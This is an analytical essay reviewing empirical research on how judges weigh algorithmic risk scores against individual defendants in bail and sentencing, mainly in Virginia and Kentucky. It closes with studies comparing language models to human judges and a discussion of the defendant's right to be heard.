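*M*ⱼ is the share of people released by judge *j* who then missed court or were arrested again. The other term is what that share would have been if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. For example, if a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison would be with the 80 lowest scorers. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides increased the share who missed court or were arrested again.

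Some of those 80 lowest scorers would have been in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from the most lenient judges. These judges released nearly everyone below a certain score, so the researchers could see how that whole group behaved. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, the group resembled the low scorers who came before other judges.

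On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10 percent did better.

These successful judges are the best evidence that unrecorded facts can improve a forecast. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, so the difference seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain people with an address in another state, although having one predicted little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been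 arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants.

A court could not let only the good judges override the algorithm, because the estimates are too imprecise to identify which judges those are. The good judges resembled the others in experience, demographics and politics. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but a court could not fairly assign the power to override on that basis. It could instead train all its judges to look for the kinds of facts that the better ones used, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

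The setting limits what the study can show about individual attention. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the judge usually asked no questions, and the hearing took less than five minutes. So the unrecorded facts were mostly remarks in a report, such as a note that the defendant was homeless or that an officer thought him a threat to a witness. The study shows that most judges handle such remarks badly, but not how well they would do after a proper conversation with the defendant.

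### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

None of these studies settles whether judges do better with a score than without one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on that question in Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment used the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors, including age and criminal history, to rate a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. In a randomly chosen set of bail hearings, the judge received the ratings and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature. In the other hearings, the judge received neither.

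| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge agreed with the tool | 70% | 76% |

The researchers counted it as a mistake to require cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or to release on a signature someone who then behaved badly. They could not observe the first kind of mistake directly. But because assignment was random, both groups should have contained about the same proportion of people who would behave well. If judges with the score released more of those people on a signature, they must have required cash from fewer. The researchers could therefore use the people who were released to calculate the difference in mistakes between the groups, though not the total in each group.

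Judges' decisions were not significantly more accurate when they saw the score, perhaps because it changed so few of them. Judges agreed with the tool 70 percent of the time without seeing it, and only about six percentage points more often when they saw it.

Following the tool alone would have been worse than letting the judge decide, with or without the score, at least for missed court dates and violent crime. This result is compatible with the study by Angelova and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. The tool in Dane County recommended cash bail much more often than the judges required it. If both kinds of mistake count equally, requiring cash from people with a 40 percent risk will be wrong 60 times in 100. A harsh cut-off therefore makes a tool look inaccurate even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate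 fixed. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend too much detention.

The Wisconsin result means that adding a score to a judge's own assessment of the young man does not reliably combine the strengths of both. It also does not support replacing her with a tool whose cut-off is too strict.

### How predictable one life is

A better-informed judge might still hope to succeed where these judges failed. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quoted and disagreed with, thought that anyone who knew all the causes at work in a delinquent's life could predict his future perfectly, barring accidents. On that view, a poor forecast only means that the forecaster didn't know enough about those causes.

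The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict what happens to a family from a very detailed record. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who reported the results in 2020, used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around the turn of the century. They gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables. The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They built their models using the outcomes for some families, and the organisers tested the predictions on others.

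The best models explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well, so the extra facts and better algorithms added very little.

Those teams had only data, so Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length and published their explanation in 2024. Some important events had happened after the child was nine, when the data stopped. Other influences were there all along, but the survey had no questions about them or had questions that were too crude. And some combinations of circumstances were so rare that no model could learn their effects from a few thousand families.

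The omission claim is right that the survey missed some influences. A judge who asks the young man why he stole the tools may hear about a debt that no form records. But families in the interviews were explaining what had already happened, and an event that seems decisive afterwards might not have stood out beforehand. A good interview could therefore tell a judge a lot about a person without improving the forecast much.

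The challenge did not include crime among its outcomes, and its predictions were for six years ahead, compared with three for Virginia's form. Some of the same limits must still apply at sentencing. The judge can call the warehouse and learn that the young man's supervisor thinks well of him, but if the warehouse closes next spring, neither her judgment nor the form's score could have accounted for that.

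## How sentencing judges weigh the score against the person

A judge can accept a forecast that a young man may well steal again and still decide that he is too young for prison. Judges in Virginia have had risk scores available at sentencing since July 2002, and most of what researchers know about how judges weigh the score against the person comes from there.

The fullest study is by Stevenson and Doleac, who circulated a draft in 2019 and published a revised version in 2024 with some figures changed. They studied the form Virginia used until 2013 for drug, larceny and fraud offenders. It counted unemployment and marital status as well as age, gender and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more earlier adult incarcerations.

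If an offender's risk score fell below the cut-off, an official ticked a box on the cover sheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score itself was only in the worksheets behind it. A judge could ignore the tick without explaining why, because a sentence in the ordinary range still complied with the guidelines. But she had to give a written reason if she wanted to give an alternative punishment to someone who had no tick.

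### Either side of the cut-off

Two defendants whose totals fall just below and just above the cut-off are probably very similar, but only one of them has the tick. A sudden difference between their sentences is therefore likely to come from the tick itself. Stevenson and Doleac measured that difference with a standard method called regression discontinuity, which in simplified form fits this equation:

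$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 h + \beta_3 sh$$

Here *Y* is the expected sentence, *s* is the number of points above or below the cut-off, and *h* is 1 for people above it and 0 for people below. The equation allows the expected sentence to rise gradually with the score, at a different rate on each side of the cut-off, so β₂ is the jump at the cut-off.

In the draft, defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), which accompanies the published article, reports that sentences were about 1.75 months longer just above the cut-off, in a group whose average sentence was 10.7 months. Officials could have biased the comparison by changing a sympathetic defendant's answers to get him under the cut-off. The researchers looked for signs of this, such as a sudden change in defendants'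 ages or records at the cut-off, and found none.

The tick mattered, but judges often went against it. They gave an alternative sentence to 44 percent of defendants with the tick and 16 percent of those without it.

Judges in Virginia also paid attention to risk before they had risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac estimated what earlier defendants would have scored and found that those with higher estimates were already getting longer sentences. This relationship became about a quarter stronger once judges received the form. Abolishing the form would therefore have weakened the influence of predicted risk on sentences but not ended it.

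### Before and after 2002

The cut-off comparison can't show whether the form changed sentencing overall, because everyone in it had a score. For that, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants before and after the state adopted the form, using ineligible defendants to allow for other changes in the courts:

$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}})$$

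*E* is the average outcome for defendants eligible for the form, and *I* is the average for everyone else, such as people convicted of assault or burglary. The main analysis covered 64,675 cases from the two years on either side of July 2002.

Virginia's legislature had wanted to divert a quarter of these offenders from prison, but the form had no measurable effect on how many eligible defendants went to jail or prison, or for how long. Low scorers were treated more leniently than before. Since the average stayed the same, high scorers must have been treated more harshly. In the draft, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest estimated risk. Judges seem to have treated an unchecked box as a reason for prison, although the form contained no such instruction.

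This undermines the defence that Virginia's form can only help a defendant. Officially, a high total leaves the ordinary recommendation unchanged, but a defendant who would have scored high had a better chance of probation before the form existed. People who make the respect claim can fairly say that judges added punishment because of a forecast, at least in the early years.

The form also failed to reduce reoffending. If judges had imprisoned more dangerous people in place of safer ones, new felony convictions should have fallen. The appendix instead gives an estimated rise of 0.8 percentage points within three years of sentencing, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8. That interval rules out all but a very small improvement. The draft reported a statistically significant rise of about one point, but the published article concludes only that the form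 produced no detectable gain in public safety.

The researchers found no evidence for one possible explanation, that prison made high scorers more likely to offend later and so offset the crimes they could not commit while locked up. People just above the cut-off, who were more likely to be imprisoned, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven. This counts against Tonry's conclusion that prison tends to increase reoffending, though only for people near Virginia's cut-off. The result was also not statistically significant when the researchers counted convictions instead of charges.

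Virginia's risk assessment form for sex offenders can only raise the top of the recommended range. After the state introduced it, sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, but sentences for rape fell, as Stevenson and Doleac found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*. In the draft of their main study, they estimated the fall at about 24 percent.

Several judges offered an explanation in interviews. A judge who shows leniency to a man who then commits another rape may face public anger, while a judge who imprisons a harmless man seldom hears about it. A low score helps the lenient judge defend the decision. If this is right, some judges used the score more to protect themselves than to learn about the defendant. This explanation doesn't account for the opposite pattern in sexual assault cases.

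### Leniency to young defendants

Youth can make defendants less blameworthy but more likely to reoffend, and Virginia's judges gave considerable weight to the reduced blame. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative to jail or prison, whether or not the risk assessment recommended one. Young defendants' sentences were also about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same score and the same judge.

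Even so, the form raised young defendants' chance of jail or prison by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants after 2002. To find out how much judges' leniency had reduced the form's effect, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Rise in the chance of jail or prison, relative to older defendants | Actual | Full compliance |
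|---|---|---|
| Under 23, 2019 draft | 4 points | 15 points |
| Under 23, range of checks in the 2023 appendix | 3.9 to 4.9 points | 7.6 to 15.8 points |
| Under 30, 2023 appendix | 3.5 points | 9.4 points |

The simulated range is wide because "following the form" can mean several things. The smallest figure is based on low-risk offenders serving a year in a local jail instead of going to prison, with judges keeping their discretion over everyone above the cut-off. The largest is based on low-risk offenders avoiding confinement altogether and everyone above the cut-off getting the average sentence for their score and recommended range, so a judge could no longer be lenient with a particular young man because of his age.

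These figures compare young defendants with older ones, so they don't necessarily mean that more young people would have gone to prison. If judges had followed every tick and otherwise decided as they did, the chance of jail or prison would have fallen by about 19 percentage points overall. Because about 27 percent of eligible defendants were under 23, this implies a fall of roughly 10 points for them and more than 22 for everyone else. But in the version with the largest relative rise, young defendants' chance of confinement would have gone up by about 4 points.

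Strict compliance would therefore have had considerable benefits. The published article lists less incarceration as the main benefit and longer sentences for young people as a cost. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a 2026 article, quotes another cost from the published article, "a small increase in recidivism".

### A different aim or a mistake

Stevenson and Doleac think the judges who were lenient with young defendants had a different aim and were not misjudging the risk. Their leniency fits a trend in the law. Vermont, for example, planned to bring defendants up to age 20 into its juvenile courts. A judge can know that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still not want to imprison him because the judge thinks young adults are less to blame.

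Other departures from the form also look like mercy. Judges were more lenient to women than to men with the same score, perhaps because they did not want to separate mothers from their children. They were more lenient to unemployed defendants too, possibly out of sympathy for people who broke the law because they were poor. Neither pattern would be expected if judges only wanted to imprison the people most likely to reoffend.

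The researchers also checked whether judges departed from the form because they had a better idea of the risk. They built their own risk score from a wider set of recorded facts, and in the draft it did not predict which defendants judges would spare. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their score was hardly more accurate than the state's and used only recorded facts. If a judge spared a man because his employer had spoken for him in court, the judge's forecast might have been better, but the test would have missed it.

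Comparing people with equal scores can also suggest that judges are showing mercy towards youth when they are not. A young man gets more points for his age, so if his total equals an older man's, he usually has fewer points for something else, such as past convictions. A judge who considered only criminal records would therefore be more lenient to the young man. That judge would be roughly following Monahan's rule that only past crimes should count as evidence of risk. Stevenson and Doleac partly allow for differences in criminal record by comparing defendants with the same recommended sentence, which also reflects their records.

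Maturity and blameworthiness may not fully explain why judges are lenient toward young offenders. *Happy Birthday, Go to Jail* (Campbell, 2023) compared Pennsylvania offenders sentenced just before and just after they turned 20. Those who had just turned 20 were 3.5 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. Nobody becomes more mature or more blameworthy overnight, so judges were apparently reacting to the age itself. The study did not involve risk scores, but it shows that judges' leniency can depend on a category as arbitrary as an age bracket on a form.

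The published article is more cautious than the draft, calling the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". That wording seems about right, because the size and consistency of the leniency make a simple forecasting mistake unlikely, but the data do not include any judge's reasons for sparing a particular person. To separate aims from mistakes, researchers would have to ask judges for a forecast before sentencing.

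If judges care about more than risk, studies that count every lenient decision about a high-risk teenager as an error exaggerate how badly judges predict risk. Stevenson and Doleac expect this problem even in bail research, since a judge may dislike jailing teenagers even when the law requires her to consider only risk.

### Leniency and race

Judges were less lenient with Black defendants. In their appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compare defendants who had the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence, and find that Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer. The gap remained when they controlled for their own risk score, which included race to make it as accurate as possible. In a revised abstract, they report that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was white.

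The scores themselves also favoured white defendants, who were 11 percentage points more likely to get the tick than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The form did not ask about race, and the gap came mainly from its questions about earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marriage.

The gap between Black and white defendants' sentences did not measurably change across the state after 2002, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so replacing some of their discretion with an unequal score made little overall difference. In an exploratory part of the draft, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants in the courts where the score had the most influence. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because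 the judges in those courts may also have differed in other ways.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a second Virginia study that supports the finding about unequal leniency. Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. When the form recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges refused it more often to Black defendants, who were 6 percent less likely to get probation than similar white defendants and served about a month longer on average. The recommendations did reduce the gap between men's and women's sentences.

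Ho's results on incarceration appear to contradict Stevenson and Doleac's because the two cover different groups. Ho's results concern the people who received a recommendation. According to Tulane University, a recommendation raised a low-risk offender's chance of avoiding jail or prison by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Stevenson and Doleac also found that people who received a recommendation benefited, but their before-and-after comparison included the losses of everyone who didn't get one.

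Ho also concludes that following the form reduces reoffending. Among low-risk offenders, about 14 percent reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with nearly 26 percent when the judge chose incarceration. But a judge who rejects a recommendation may have heard something worrying about the defendant, so the difference might reflect real dangers that judges noticed and the form missed.

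Whether leniency is equal also depends on how it is measured. Stevenson (2025) gives an example from work with Aurelie Ouss on a bail reform in Philadelphia. In a hypothetical case, 70 of every 100 Black defendants would have had to pay cash bail without a reform, but only 10 of every 100 white defendants. A reform that spares 10 of every 100 people in each group looks equal, but it helps every white defendant it could have helped and only one in seven of the Black defendants. In Philadelphia, Black defendants gained more in absolute terms, but white defendants who stood to benefit were more likely to do so.

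The finding that Virginia's racial gap did not change is an absolute comparison, so it doesn't show whether Black and white defendants who could have benefited from the form had an equal chance of doing so. Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little sign of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but also found few good studies.

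Class can also affect how judges use risk information. In an experiment published in 2020, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked practising judges to sentence fictional defendants, some poor and some better off. Giving the judges risk information made them less likely to imprison the better-off defendants but more likely to imprison the poor ones, perhaps because it brought stereotypes about poor people to mind. Because the researchers wrote the cases, they could ensure that the defendants differed only in class, which is never possible with court records. However, the judges were reading short descriptions, not sentencing people in front of them.

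These results suggest that even if a developer removed every question that disadvantages Black or poor defendants, judges could still trust a low score less when the defendant is Black or poor. Stevenson and Doleac warn that an algorithm designed to produce less biased scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

### Judges, counties and treatment places

How much a recommendation helped also depended heavily on which judge received it. In *Assessing Risk*, Garrett and Monahan examined Virginia's records for fiscal year 2016. Of 7,416 offenders with a completed form, 46 percent scored as low risk, and only 42 percent of those received the recommended alternative sentence. Judges also gave alternative sentences to 941 higher-risk offenders, so about four in ten people who received one had no recommendation for it.

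Individual judges followed the recommendation for between 7 and 85 percent of low-risk offenders. Some variation would arise by chance, since the typical judge had only about 30 such cases that year. But if every judge had been equally likely to follow the recommendation, at the average rate of 41 percent, most would have fallen between about 23 and 59 percent, a much narrower range than the actual one. The rate also varied from 22 to 67 percent across judicial circuits, the areas into which Virginia divides its trial courts.

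Garrett and Monahan's team then surveyed every circuit judge in the state to find out why, and 85 replied, slightly more than half. Most agreed that risk should play a part in sentencing eligible drug and property offenders. But a judge can make little use of a recommendation for drug treatment where none is available. Seventy percent rated local treatment and other alternatives as "less than adequate", and another 5 percent called them virtually non-existent. One judge wrote that several counties in the circuit had no residential treatment at all.

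To check this explanation, the researchers compared circuits by how much mental health and drug treatment they provided. An offender's chance of getting an alternative with no jail term rose from 44 percent in the circuits with the fewest services to 71 percent in those with the most. Only 42 percent of low-risk offenders in the state got any alternative, so these percentages must describe a narrower group, probably offenders whom judges had already decided to divert. If so, the availability of treatment may affect what kind of alternative people get more than whether they get one.

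The comparison also can't prove that treatment places caused the difference, because a county that pays for treatment may also have voters and judges who prefer it to jail. A shortage of places couldn't explain why two judges in the same courthouse made different decisions, or why Black defendants got longer sentences than white defendants with the same score before the same judge. But a judge can hardly choose a sentence to suit the young man if jail is the only one available, and a state could remove that practical obstacle.

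Other judges distrusted the form itself. About 12 percent were uncomfortable with risk assessment at sentencing or preferred their own judgement, and one told the researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." According to the draft of Stevenson and Doleac's study, the same survey showed that half the judges always or almost always considered the form, while 38 percent relied mainly on experience. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reported that 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the form, so some may not have understood it well.

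Judges who answer a survey about risk scores are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't. Their answers also describe how they think they decide. A judge can sincerely believe that she always considers the risk assessment form while giving it almost no weight.

### Scores that judges stopped using

The influence of Virginia's form faded quickly. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative gradually fell from 45–50 percent to 35–40 percent by 2017. Judges may have lost interest once the training sessions ended, or they may have tried the form and learned little from it. The decline has not continued. Judges followed about half of the form's recommendations in fiscal year 2025.

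In Pennsylvania, judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's risk instrument and called it useless or a waste of time, according to a 2023 study by Dasha Pruss based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials. The main reasons were that the state's sentencing commission had weakened the instrument after years of public opposition, information about it reached judges poorly, and counties already had their own habits about when to order a pre-sentence report. Distrust of algorithms mattered less. Problems like these can keep courts from using even an accurate tool.

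Kentucky's experience with bail was similar, even though its law was firmer. In 2011 the state required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on release, and made release without cash bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The typical judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

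Two 2019 studies of Kentucky, one by Stevenson and one by Alex Albright, found that racial gaps grew after the reform, mostly because judges in some places adopted the recommendations more than judges in others. If the judges who follow the tool work mainly in whiter counties, such a gap can open even when every judge treats the defendants in her own court equally.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this resistance to judges' incentives. Kentucky's voters elect their judges, and Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, so judges in both states have reason to fear a released defendant committing a notorious crime. New Jersey also introduced risk scores as part of a bail reform, and its jail population fell steeply. Governors appoint the judges there, and governors of both parties supported the reform. New Jersey changed much else about bail at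 the same time, so the drop can't be credited to the score alone or to how the state chooses judges.

### What the judge knew about the person

Few of these studies record what the judge knew about the defendant's life. Virginia's database contains the offence, the answers on the forms and the sentence, but not what the lawyer or the defendant said, or whether anyone mentioned a child or a new job. Many of the state's felony cases have no pre-sentence report, so the judge may have known little more than the researchers did.

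A judge who overrides a score has therefore not necessarily considered the defendant as an individual. Suppose two judges are each lenient with half of the young defendants who have high scores. One listens to every case and picks out the people whose lives have changed, while the other is lenient when she is in a good mood. Their averages would be the same. Even the 23 percent reduction for young defendants could come from judges treating all of them more leniently because of their age, without considering how mature each one was.

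Sometimes the judge didn't choose the sentence. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in some of those the prosecutor and defence lawyer had already agreed on a specific sentence, having been able to see the form while they negotiated. Officials also failed to complete the form in up to 30 percent of the cases that seemed eligible, most often when there was an agreed sentence. A departure that looks like leniency by the judge may therefore have come from a plea agreement.

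The research also comes almost entirely from the United States, and the best of it from one state with a simple form. A British judge, who reads the score as part of a pre-sentence report, might treat it quite differently from a judge who sees a tick on a cover sheet. Older British research on bail, such as a 2001 study by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton cited by Manchanda and colleagues, analysed the simple rules that might explain courts' decisions, not how judges respond to a score.

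Appeals don't necessarily show how much a risk score affected a sentence. In *Brooks v. Commonwealth* (2004), a Virginia defendant objected that the judge had considered a sentencing recommendation that was longer because of his risk score. The law allowed two to ten years, and the state's court of appeals held that the judge had properly used his discretion within those limits. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) points out that the court never asked how much the judge had relied on the score, although there was evidence that he preferred the longer recommendation. Brooks had no way to find out how many months the score had added to his sentence.

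## Being heard, and machines that can read the whole file

The risk instruments in most courts work from short lists of recorded answers. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can process a whole file. Suppose a court gave one the full file on the young man who stole the power tools: the pre-sentence report, a letter from his supervisor at the warehouse, another from his daughter's mother, and the statement he wants to make before sentence. Suppose the system was also at least as good as an experienced judge, either at forecasting whether he would steal again or at recommending a sentence. How much of the objection would still apply depends partly on whether the system was making the forecast or recommending the sentence.

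### What a full reading would answer

The omission claim would be much weaker if the system recommended a sentence, because it could consider the job, the debt behind the theft and what prison would do to the daughter. If it only forecast reconviction, the judge would still have to weigh the daughter's loss. Either way, the system could not use what nobody had written down. The Scottish report on Carrie Villiers left out her denial that she had bitten the police officer, so even a careful reader could not have learned of it from the report. A judge could have asked her, though a court could also let a system question defendants.

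The inference claim would be about as strong as before, because the system would still rely on patterns from other people's lives. A fuller file would allow a closer comparison, but it would also make the choice of reference class hard to see, since nobody could easily list the features that determined which people counted as similar.

The respect claim would also apply if the system forecast reoffending, however accurately. A system that recommended a punishment for the theft alone would avoid this objection. But a model trained on judges' past sentences probably wouldn't, because judges punished likely reoffenders more heavily even before they had risk scores.

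Only the hearing claim remains. Someone who values hearings only because they bring out facts should be satisfied with this system, so anyone who still objects must think that being heard by another person has value apart from the accuracy of the sentence.

### Whether sympathy makes a difference

Current models can decide complicated legal cases from written materials. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. A general had been convicted of helping an army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In some versions he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal. The versions also differed in whether the precedent supported the conviction. The legal question was what counts as aiding a crime, so the general's later conduct should not have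 mattered.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The contrast was sharpest when the precedent supported the conviction:

| Share who upheld the conviction | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

A group of 91 law students decided much as GPT-4o did. Telling GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy, and that it should too, did not make sympathy affect its decisions. In 14 further tests, mostly of newer models, a sympathetic defendant did better in three and worse in one. Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models picked up subtle cues because they received the full documents, while GPT-4o received summaries of the longest ones. This explanation is doubtful because the sympathetic details were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

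The judges' results are fragile. Only about eight judges saw each version, and those who saw the sympathetic general upheld his conviction more often when the precedent was against it, which is hard to explain on any theory. A second comparison did not repeat the sympathy effect. In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident, which determined whether a cap limited the injured passenger's damages. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Making either party more likeable did not change the decisions of the model or the judges. But only 31 percent of the judges applied the cap, though the law called for it in 46 percent of their cases. They may have thought it unjust to leave a badly hurt woman without full compensation, whether or not she was likeable.

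The evidence that a sympathetic party sways judges more than it sways models comes mainly from one small experiment, which concerned guilt rather than sentencing. At sentencing, the general's regret could properly count as mitigation, and it would be a mistake for a system to give it no weight.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to what sentencing requires. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced legal rules against the justice of the particular case. Models instructed to follow the law largely disregarded justice, and models instructed to do justice disregarded the law. Asking for reasons made little difference. A sentencing judge has to do both at once, because the law limits the sentence and also requires her to consider the person.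 A court therefore has reason to worry that small changes in its instructions to a model could produce very different sentences.

### Models as sentencers

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were. The researchers treated that average as a minimal standard of accuracy because nobody knows the correct sentence.

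This is good evidence of consistency but weak evidence of individual attention. A system that imposed the judges' average sentence in both cases would score perfectly, even if removing every personal detail from the file would not have changed the sentence it imposed. To test whether a model responds properly to the person, researchers would have to change one fact at a time, such as whether the offender had a job, and check whether the sentence changed by a defensible amount.

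*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) used real cases and found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed, and were about as severe. A model that based its sentences only on the crime would produce some of that correlation, because robbers generally get longer sentences than shoplifters. Thomsen raises the deeper problem that records of past sentences do not show which ones were just, whereas a machine can learn to predict rain because weather records show whether it rained. He believes that courts usually punish too much, and a system that matched them closely would do the same.

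Some courts already use AI in sentencing, though not to read a whole file and pass sentence alone. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak introduced a sentencing tool in 2020, and other parts of the country began to follow in 2021. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), the judge enters facts such as the offender's age, occupation, marital status and record, and the tool recommends a range based on past sentences. This is closer to Chiao's proposal for predicting what other judges would do than to a machine that reads an offender's life story. In an early analysis reported by MalaysiaNow (2022), judges followed the recommendation in a third of cases, and some who departed from it gave lower sentences because of mitigating facts.

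China has gone further with language models. The South China Morning Post's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* reported that the system in Shenzhen covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, and that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day. The country's top court says AI must remain an assistant to the judge, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). But a judge with so many cases may have little time to hear the people involved.

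### The right to speak before sentence

By the seventeenth century, English courts were asking convicted people whether they had anything to say before judgment. The punishment for a serious crime was usually fixed and the accused seldom had a lawyer, so the question mainly gave him a chance to raise a legal bar to the sentence, such as a pardon. Lawyers call the convicted person's answer allocution, and its main purpose now is to seek a lighter sentence. American federal judges must address the defendant personally and let him speak, and Virginia's judges must ask whether he wants to make a statement.

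The defendant's right to speak at sentencing has survived the arrival of defence lawyers. In *Green v. United States* (1961), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that even the most persuasive lawyer may not be able to speak for a defendant as he might "with halting eloquence, speak for himself." But the Supreme Court held in *Hill v. United States* (1962) that merely failing to invite a defendant to speak is not a constitutional error. It did not decide what would follow if a judge refused a defendant who asked to speak.

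If the young man's statement only gave information, he could type it and the system could process it with everything else. But suppose the judge has already read his apology and he asks to say the same words aloud to her and the builder. Most people would think she should let him, although she would learn little. By speaking, he would be taking responsibility in front of the people he has to answer to, as well as giving them information.

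Geddes gives a historical reason to value being heard. In earlier centuries, courts relied heavily on an accused person's reputation in the community and did not inquire into his state of mind. Laws that let defendants testify reflected the newer idea that responsibility depends on what a person intended and chose. Geddes argues that statistical prediction again requires nothing from the defendant. The whole-file system would partly answer this objection, because it would use his own account of his motives. But he would have little say in how that account was interpreted unless he could also see and dispute the system's conclusions. Geddes also warns against nostalgia for the traditional picture of a self-determining individual, since crime has social causes that no single defendant controls.

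Speaking can also harm the defendant. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement left between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, but it made verdicts harsher on average with 15 of the 20 models. Wu cites research in which human jurors also reacted badly to emotional appeals. The study tested verdicts rather than sentences, and another model wrote the statements, so the result may not apply to a sincere apology after conviction. Still, it suggests that if the only purpose of the right to speak were a lighter sentence, some defendants would be better off not using it.

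An Arizona ruling of September 2026 shows that it also matters whose words a court hears. At the sentencing of a man who had shot another driver at a traffic light, the victim's family played an AI-generated video in which the dead man appeared to forgive his killer. The judge praised it as genuine. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the appeal court set aside the sentence of ten and a half years because the video presented the sister's imagined words as the victim's own. Everyone knew that the video was artificial, but the court held that this did not fix the problem. A judge who receives a polished apology from a defendant now faces a milder version of the same problem, since a chatbot may have written it.

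### An answer with reasons

A hearing also entitles the defendant to a reply. Federal judges must state their reasons for a sentence in open court, though the Supreme Court accepted a brief explanation in *Rita v. United States* (2007). If the young man's lawyer argues that the debt is gone and the job is secure, the reply should at least show whether the judge disbelieved this or thought it unimportant. The young man can then appeal, or know what he would have to change.

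The reasons people give for their decisions can be misleading. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, although it seems to have influenced them. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite decision. Posner and Saran found no such contradictions in GPT-4o's explanations. But a coherent explanation may not describe how the model reached its result, and they doubt that anyone can yet trust AI systems to explain their decisions correctly.

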